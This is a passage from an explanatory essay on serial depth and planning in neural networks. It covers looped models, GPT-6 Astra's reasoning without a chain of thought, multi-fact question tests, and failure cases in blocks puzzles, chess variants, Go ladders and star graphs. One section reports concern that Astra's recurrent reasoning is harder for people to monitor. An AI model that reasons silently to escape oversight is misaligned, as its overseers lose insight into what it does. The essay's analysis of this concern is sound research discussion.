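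That comparison shows the benefit of a longer chain more clearly than the benefit of a hierarchy. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a set of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested the two separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC Prize's hidden version of the first puzzle set. When ARC Prize replaced the two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size and kept everything else, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's without any tuning. Repeated rounds of refinement mattered much more. A single round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.

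Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Tiny Recursive Model*, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), replaces the hierarchy of networks with one two-layer network that updates both a draft answer and a set of working notes. Two slightly different versions, with 5 to 7 million parameters, solved 87.4 per cent of the sudokus and 85.3 per cent of the mazes, respectively. Using two networks, as in HRM, lowered the sudoku score to 82.4 per cent.

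The two-layer version runs 42 layers in each round. A four-layer version with fewer repetitions runs 48, but it solved only 79.5 per cent of the sudokus. At a similar depth, reusing two layers worked better than having four different ones, probably because a smaller network is less likely to memorise 1,000 examples. A long chain also helped much more when training used the whole round to adjust the weights. HRM uses only the last steps of each round, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her model that way, its score fell to 56.5 per cent, about the same as HRM's.

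The two levels in HRM differ only in how often they update. Neither has to predict where a large step would lead, which the models in Forecaster and SPlaTES must do. So the fact that HRM's hierarchy adds little is not evidence against planning in large steps.

### GPT-6 Astra

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by *The Information*, based on one anonymous source, that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra is recurrent. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that other OpenAI researchers told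 critics they had limited their use of the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

OpenAI has not published the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four, based on the assumption that the looped model has fewer distinct layers than GPT-4. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt's question about whether Astra's depth is a setting that OpenAI has kept low and could easily increase. Pachocki's statement is compatible with that possibility.

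GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a no-CoT time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. At the earlier rate of about one doubling a year, that increase would have taken roughly three years. AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that the estimate may be too high if Astra's training data contained the problems.

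*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers a wider range of skills, using 37 benchmarks from the study by Gould and colleagues, which gave GPT-5.5 a horizon of three minutes on its short-answer tests. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, which makes its horizon hard to calculate, because the horizon is the point where success falls to one half and Astra's success hardly falls on these tests. A curve fitted to only the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

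To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that the estimate depends mostly on this assumption, since Astra might well solve half of a new set of tasks lasting two to four hours. On that view, the results support a horizon above eight minutes, if Astra has a single horizon at all.

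The scores on individual benchmarks support the commenter's doubt about a single figure:

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The Tower of London is a planning test in which the player moves balls between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. Astra is much better at it than GPT-5.5, and better at chess puzzles too. But its horizon was only 23 seconds on the Tower of London and 37 seconds on chess puzzles, compared with 15 minutes on competition mathematics. Astra therefore often fails at puzzles that take a person half a minute to plan, although it solves mathematics problems that take a student much longer. In these puzzles the plan consists of single moves.

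### One fact at a time

Questions that link several known facts test serial steps more directly than mathematics does. An informal test in September 2026 compared Astra with Sol on 24 such prompts, most of them newly written, and collected 540 answers from each model. The prompts required an immediate answer, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the prompts.

Astra and Sol were each asked 20 times for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. The question was then given more steps by describing Japan by its flag and referring to the grain in its national drink. Astra was again right in all 20 attempts, and Sol was right in one.

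A harder question required the model to identify the airport that serves a certain capital, recall the inventor the airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. Different wordings of the first part made the chain of steps longer or shorter without changing the answer.

| How the question identified the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
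|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row keeps the steps of the row above and adds one at the front, so the fall in Astra's score comes from the added steps. The difference between 70 and 62 per cent is too small to mean much with 50 attempts each, but the drops before and after it are large. Astra seems to manage about four or five linked facts, and Sol about two or three. A person who knew the facts could probably answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't carry over to this task.

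Yet Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups perfectly in the benchmark tests. One possible reason is that when the prompt contains all the links, a transformer can double the number of links it has joined in each round, and so cover ten in four rounds. It can't do this with facts stored in its weights, because it must retrieve a city, for example, before it can look up that city's airport.

### Why did Astra improve?

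The new questions are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the test problems were in Astra's training data. The facts certainly were, but probably not these combinations of them. The mathematics result is less secure, since competition problems circulate widely online and AISI could not rule out contamination. Contamination could have inflated the figure even if the improvement is real.

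OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply a more capable model. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor because models are more intelligent, not because of changes in architecture. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident of this and linked the change to Astra's ability to do tasks without putting them into words. These statements are about monitoring, so they explain the improvement in silent reasoning only indirectly. They also don't describe the mechanism by which a more capable model would improve, given that it still has to retrieve one fact before it can look up the next, within a limited number of layers.

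OpenAI has since studied how its models changed from GPT-5 to Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers found that growing ability was only one reason why models write down fewer of their intermediate steps. They also named architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. If this is accurate, looping is harder to dismiss as a cause than OpenAI's first statements suggested. Inc. Russia gives no figures for how much each factor contributed.

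Looping could explain Astra's lead over Sol, even if the two models have a similar total depth. An ordinary model can't return to its earlier layers for a second fact once it has found the first, but a looped model can, because each loop runs those layers again. It can also carry a whole internal state into the next loop, whereas a written token carries at most about 18 bits. Both abilities would help most with linked facts, which is where Astra pulls ahead.

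Extra depth within Pachocki's limit could also matter more than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, in experiments with open-weight models, having about 1.3 times as many layers was associated with twice the no-CoT time horizon. If that relationship held, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, taking Sol's from 3.6 minutes to about 22. This is only a rough estimate, because the models in the experiments also differed in other ways, loops probably add less than new layers do, and Sol's depth isn't public. But it fits with what specialists in circuit complexity told the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, which is that a limit on depth rules out much only if the limit is very low.

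Not all of Astra's ability to reason silently depends on serial steps. When researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem as filler, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. Filler adds only parallel computation, so Astra had been failing some of those problems because it had too little of it. Running Astra on the same questions with one loop fewer or one more would be the most direct way to measure how much the loops contribute, but only OpenAI can do that.

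## Where does planning with few serial steps fail?

Large steps offer a way to plan far ahead without the extra depth that GPT-6 Astra may have. The argument that a network could do this in one forward pass has four premises:

1. A few large steps describe the future well enough to choose between plans.
2. The network has stored where each step leads.
3. Comparing a few combinations of steps takes little serial depth.
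4. Training leads the network to such a solution.

The trip from Lyon to Berlin meets the first three premises because its steps are familiar and their order is obvious. Each premise fails in other problems, and more depth doesn't always fix this.

### Subgoals that interfere

A few large steps describe a plan well only if completing one doesn't interfere with another. The computer scientist Gerald Sussman described a Blocks World puzzle, now known as the *Sussman anomaly*, in which the steps do interfere. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This suggests two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and each takes at most two moves by itself.

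Suppose the planner completes one subgoal before it considers the other. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C off A to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, which makes five moves in total. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but B and C are now stacked on A, and it has to move both to free A. If it then puts A on B straight away, it has to undo that too, and it needs seven moves in total. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. To find it, the planner has to start on one subgoal, complete the other, and then return to the first.

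In 1987, Korf classified subgoals by how much they interfere. Subgoals are *independent* if progress on one never affects another. They are *serialisable* if there is an order in which the planner can always complete the next subgoal without undoing earlier ones. Sussman's two subgoals are not serialisable, because a planner that never undoes a completed subgoal can get stuck in either order. The corner pieces of the Rubik's Cube aren't serialisable either, which is why Korf needed macros.

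Interference also depends on how firmly the planner commits to its early steps. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of teaching slides that builds on Korf's classes, calls two subgoals easy to combine if the planner can extend every plan for one into a plan for both. The one-move plan "put B on C" fails this test if the planner can only add moves at the end, but passes if the planner can also insert moves earlier, because "C to the table" can then go before it and "A onto B" after it. The slides recommend the firmest commitments under which most problems still pass, because loose plans take more work to handle.

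Many planning problems are difficult mainly because they combine several goals. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* showed that many standard test problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. For goals with several facts, they used the same simple search to order the facts and achieve them one by one. Mao and colleagues' results on network depth also assume a single goal, so when goals interfere, a network may need more depth than those results suggest.

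Searching over single moves would solve Sussman's puzzle, but it gives up the advantage of large steps. Using a better abstraction takes less computation. The rule "clear the blocks you need, then build from the bottom up" gives the three-move solution directly and also works for taller towers.

### Unfamiliar situations

A stored prediction is useful only while it remains true. Chess variants are a good test because the pieces can move as usual while the positions look unfamiliar. In Fischer random chess (Chess960), the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Ruoss and colleagues entered a 9-million-parameter version of their searchless network in fast games on Lichess. Its rating was 2,054 in ordinary chess but only 1,539 in Fischer random chess against other programs.

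Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested knowledge of the rules separately from skill. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the network on such positions and on two variants, Fischer random chess and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. In each variant, the network played against weakened versions of Stockfish or of a related program that supports Horde.

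| Variant | Legal moves | Rating compared with the search program at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 115 points higher |
| Fischer random | 99.4% | 124 points lower |
| Horde | 96.0% | 360 points lower |

The network still mostly followed the rules of chess, but it was much worse at choosing good moves. On artificial boards with two to four rooks and up to 15 knights, it made a legal move 90 per cent of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2 per cent of the time. Its performance fell only slightly on positions closer to those in its training. It fully solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones.

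Predicting the result of a large step is more like judging a chess position than like applying the rule for how a knight moves, so it may fail in an unfamiliar situation. The planner may then have to return to small steps, whose results it can still predict, and so need many serial steps again.

We can't tell from the tournament how much search itself helps, because Stockfish also evaluates positions differently from the network. Against the people and programs that chose to play it on Lichess, the network earned about the same rating in Fischer random chess (1,571) as in ordinary chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the variant weakens both sides.

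Hamrick and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only the amount of search. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman and tested it on new ones. When MuZero searched with its learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that performance dropped sharply as the model's errors accumulated. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially when MuZero had trained on few mazes, but the improvement levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would achieve. Even with the perfect simulator, the search relied on a policy and a value function learned from the training mazes.

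Adding serial steps therefore helps little here, and more varied training helps more. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that learning suitable abstractions may matter at least as much as learning a better model.

An opponent can also create unfamiliar situations on purpose. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost more than 90 per cent of its games to a program trained to find its weaknesses. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then surrounds and captures it. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the weakness affects leading Go programs even when they search extensively.

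Changing the architecture helped more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block Go networks, one with only convolutional blocks and one with three transformer blocks among the ten. Transformer blocks can relate distant points on the board directly. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the attacker beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of games and the mixed network in 24 per cent.

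### Long forced lines

Comparing large steps takes little depth if the planner can look up each result at once, but in a *ladder* in Go, the result may depend on a single stone at the other end of the board. The attacker threatens to capture a group of stones, and the defender has only one move that escapes. The attacker then has only one move that renews the threat, and the pattern repeats one space further along the diagonal, sometimes for dozens of moves. The defender loses the whole group if the ladder reaches the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones, but gets away if it reaches one of the defender's own stones.

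In a Go ladder, "chase this group" would make an excellent large step because it replaces dozens of moves with one decision and has only two outcomes. Beginners learn early to read ladders, either by following the moves one by one or by looking along the diagonal for the first stone in the way.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that a very strong program had much more trouble with ladders. The program is an open version of AlphaZero with 20 blocks, and an early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The researchers trained the final version on about 20 million games against itself and tested it on 100 ladder positions during training. Its performance usually improved while the *learning rate* (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed the same, got worse when they lowered the rate, and later recovered. The program still made mistakes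 late in training, and they concluded that it never fully mastered ladders.

Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped but did not remove the mistakes. A tree search divides its simulations among many moves, so few may reach the end of a long line. For example, if 80 per cent of the simulations at each turn followed the correct move, only about one in 7,500 (0.8⁴⁰) would reach the end of a 40-move ladder, so even 6,400 simulations would probably not be enough. A program that played out the ladder directly would need only 40 predictions, but they would have to run in series.

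The network's 20 blocks contain 40 convolutional layers, and each layer carries information one point further. The board is 19 points wide, so limited reach does not seem to be the problem. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to learning the general rule for ladders and memorise particular ones instead.

Ju and colleagues tested this more directly with their two ten-block networks, which had learned from a million human games. They froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the defender would escape, using about 1.6 million ladders, half of which ended in escape. The output predicted 59 per cent of new ladders correctly with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one. This test measures how much information about ladders each network holds, but not whether the network uses that information to choose moves.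 The difference between them suggests that architecture matters even when the number of blocks stays the same, but a 20 per cent error rate is still high for something beginners learn.

KataGo's developer took the calculation of ladders out of the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explains that ordinary code works out the ladders and KataGo receives the results as part of its input. More serial steps therefore fix this failure, provided that the program uses them on the one sequence of moves that matters.

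Many forced lines cannot be solved with a simple rule like looking along a diagonal. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions a difficult problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* that programs like AlphaZero have not settled. The P-completeness of exact planning under uncertainty suggests that some environments have no shortcut. If there is none, neither better training nor a different architecture of the same depth can replace the missing steps.

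### A solution that training misses

A network can have enough layers to make a plan and still not learn to do so. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses star graphs like the railway lines in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but its model has to write out the whole route from the centre to the terminus, not just the first stop. Working backwards from the terminus is again the easy method.

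In ordinary training, known as *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. This makes most of the route trivial to predict. Once the model has seen the first stop, it can find the second by following the only connection that leads outwards, and it can find later stops the same way without using the terminus. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

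The cheat doesn't work for the first stop, because the centre has several connections leading outwards. But once the model has learned the cheat, only the first stop still trains it to look ahead, and that signal is very weak. Suppose finding the stop takes five operations in a row, and the model could learn any of four operations at each stage. Only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations reliably gives the right answer. A combination with four correct operations out of five does no better than guessing, so training can't approach the solution gradually. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of operations.

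Transformers and a recurrent type of network called Mamba learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right line about as often as they would by guessing, or one time in five when there were five lines. When given a random first stop, they almost always followed that line to its end, even if it led to the wrong terminus.

Two changes to the training helped. One was to make the networks write the route backwards from the terminus, after which even those trained from scratch learned the task. This shows that the order of the tokens matters, but it doesn't prove that the networks had enough depth for the original task, since each token takes only one look-up when the route is written backwards.

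Bachmann and Nagarajan's other change gives better evidence about depth. They replaced the correct route in the input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the networks had to work out every stop from the question alone. Most networks couldn't learn even the training examples this way. But on some of the easier graphs, they learned the whole route, including the first stop, with no more layers than before. The depth was therefore sufficient for those graphs, but the networks had failed to use it with ordinary training. On graphs with five lines, GPT-2 Large learned the stops near the terminus first, which suggests it had found the backward method.

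Later work changes what the network has to predict. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) attributes the failure to training only in the forward direction, and trains a model to predict the previous token as well as the next one. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) uses the same graphs to test a method that predicts several coming tokens together. This method is much lighter than earlier ones, which needed an additional transformer block for each extra token. Easier training examples also help, as they did for the small transformers that learned to merge paths. All these remedies give the network more to learn from than one all-or-nothing token, and none relies on extra depth.

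### Replanning after each step

A shallow planner may not have to get the whole future right. It can choose one large step, observe what happens and plan again, so only the next step has to be good. Engineers have long used this method, called *model-predictive control*. Hamrick and colleagues note that such planning at decision time often copes well with uncertainty and new situations, but may not be enough when rewards are rare or in strategic games like Go.

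Replanning can prevent small errors from ruining a long plan. If each of 200 steps has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is more than 86 per cent. But on average there are only two errors, and if the system can correct each with a few extra steps, the plan still succeeds. Now suppose that one error in 20 is impossible to undo. The chance of avoiding all such errors is

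(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ = 0.90

so the system still succeeds nine times out of ten. Large steps help further because they leave fewer decisions. With four decisions and the same 1 per cent chance of error in each, the whole plan is right 96 per cent of the time without any corrections.

The reply works well for the trip to Berlin. If the drive takes 80 minutes instead of the 40 in the stored prediction, the traveller loses only time, because they can look for a later flight on arrival.

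Planning with few serial steps works less well when getting the next step right requires most of the plan. In the star graph, several paths leave a central node and only one reaches the goal, so the hard decision comes first. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the error happens at this first step, unlike errors that build up over a long answer. Whether replanning helps depends on whether a wrong choice can be undone. For example, a traveller might have to guess which of five train lines reaches the destination. If trains run in both directions, a traveller who never repeats a line always arrives, after three attempts on average. If trains run only outwards, the traveller arrives one time in five.

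A shallow planner can notice too late that a ladder in Go will fail. Each move of the chase looks good because it leaves the defender only one way out, and the planner may not see the stone that saves the defender until that stone is a few moves away. The planner can stop then, but it has already left a long trail of badly placed stones.

A planner that replans after every move and keeps no memory can repeat the same mistake forever, even in Sussman's blocks problem, where a mistake only wastes moves because blocks can always go back on the table. Suppose the planner always works on "A on B" first if that subgoal is unmet. After it has put A on B, it has to take A off to put B on C. "A on B" is then unmet again, so it puts A back. The searchless chess networks, which receive only the current board as input, have a similar weakness. Ruoss and colleagues' network could drift between winning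 plans and threw away games. Mészáros and colleagues' network also threw away games, by letting them end in a draw by repetition. DRC avoids some of this by keeping its plan from one move to the next.

Replanning is least useful after a step that the planner can't undo, such as checking in a suitcase with a passport inside or pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. The planner has to recognise such steps in advance. A box in a corner is a simple local pattern, and DRC tends to avoid such pushes. It is harder to see that a box placed too early will block the others, and DRC sometimes made this mistake. More serial steps before the first push fixed those failures, but replanning after the push was too late to fix them.
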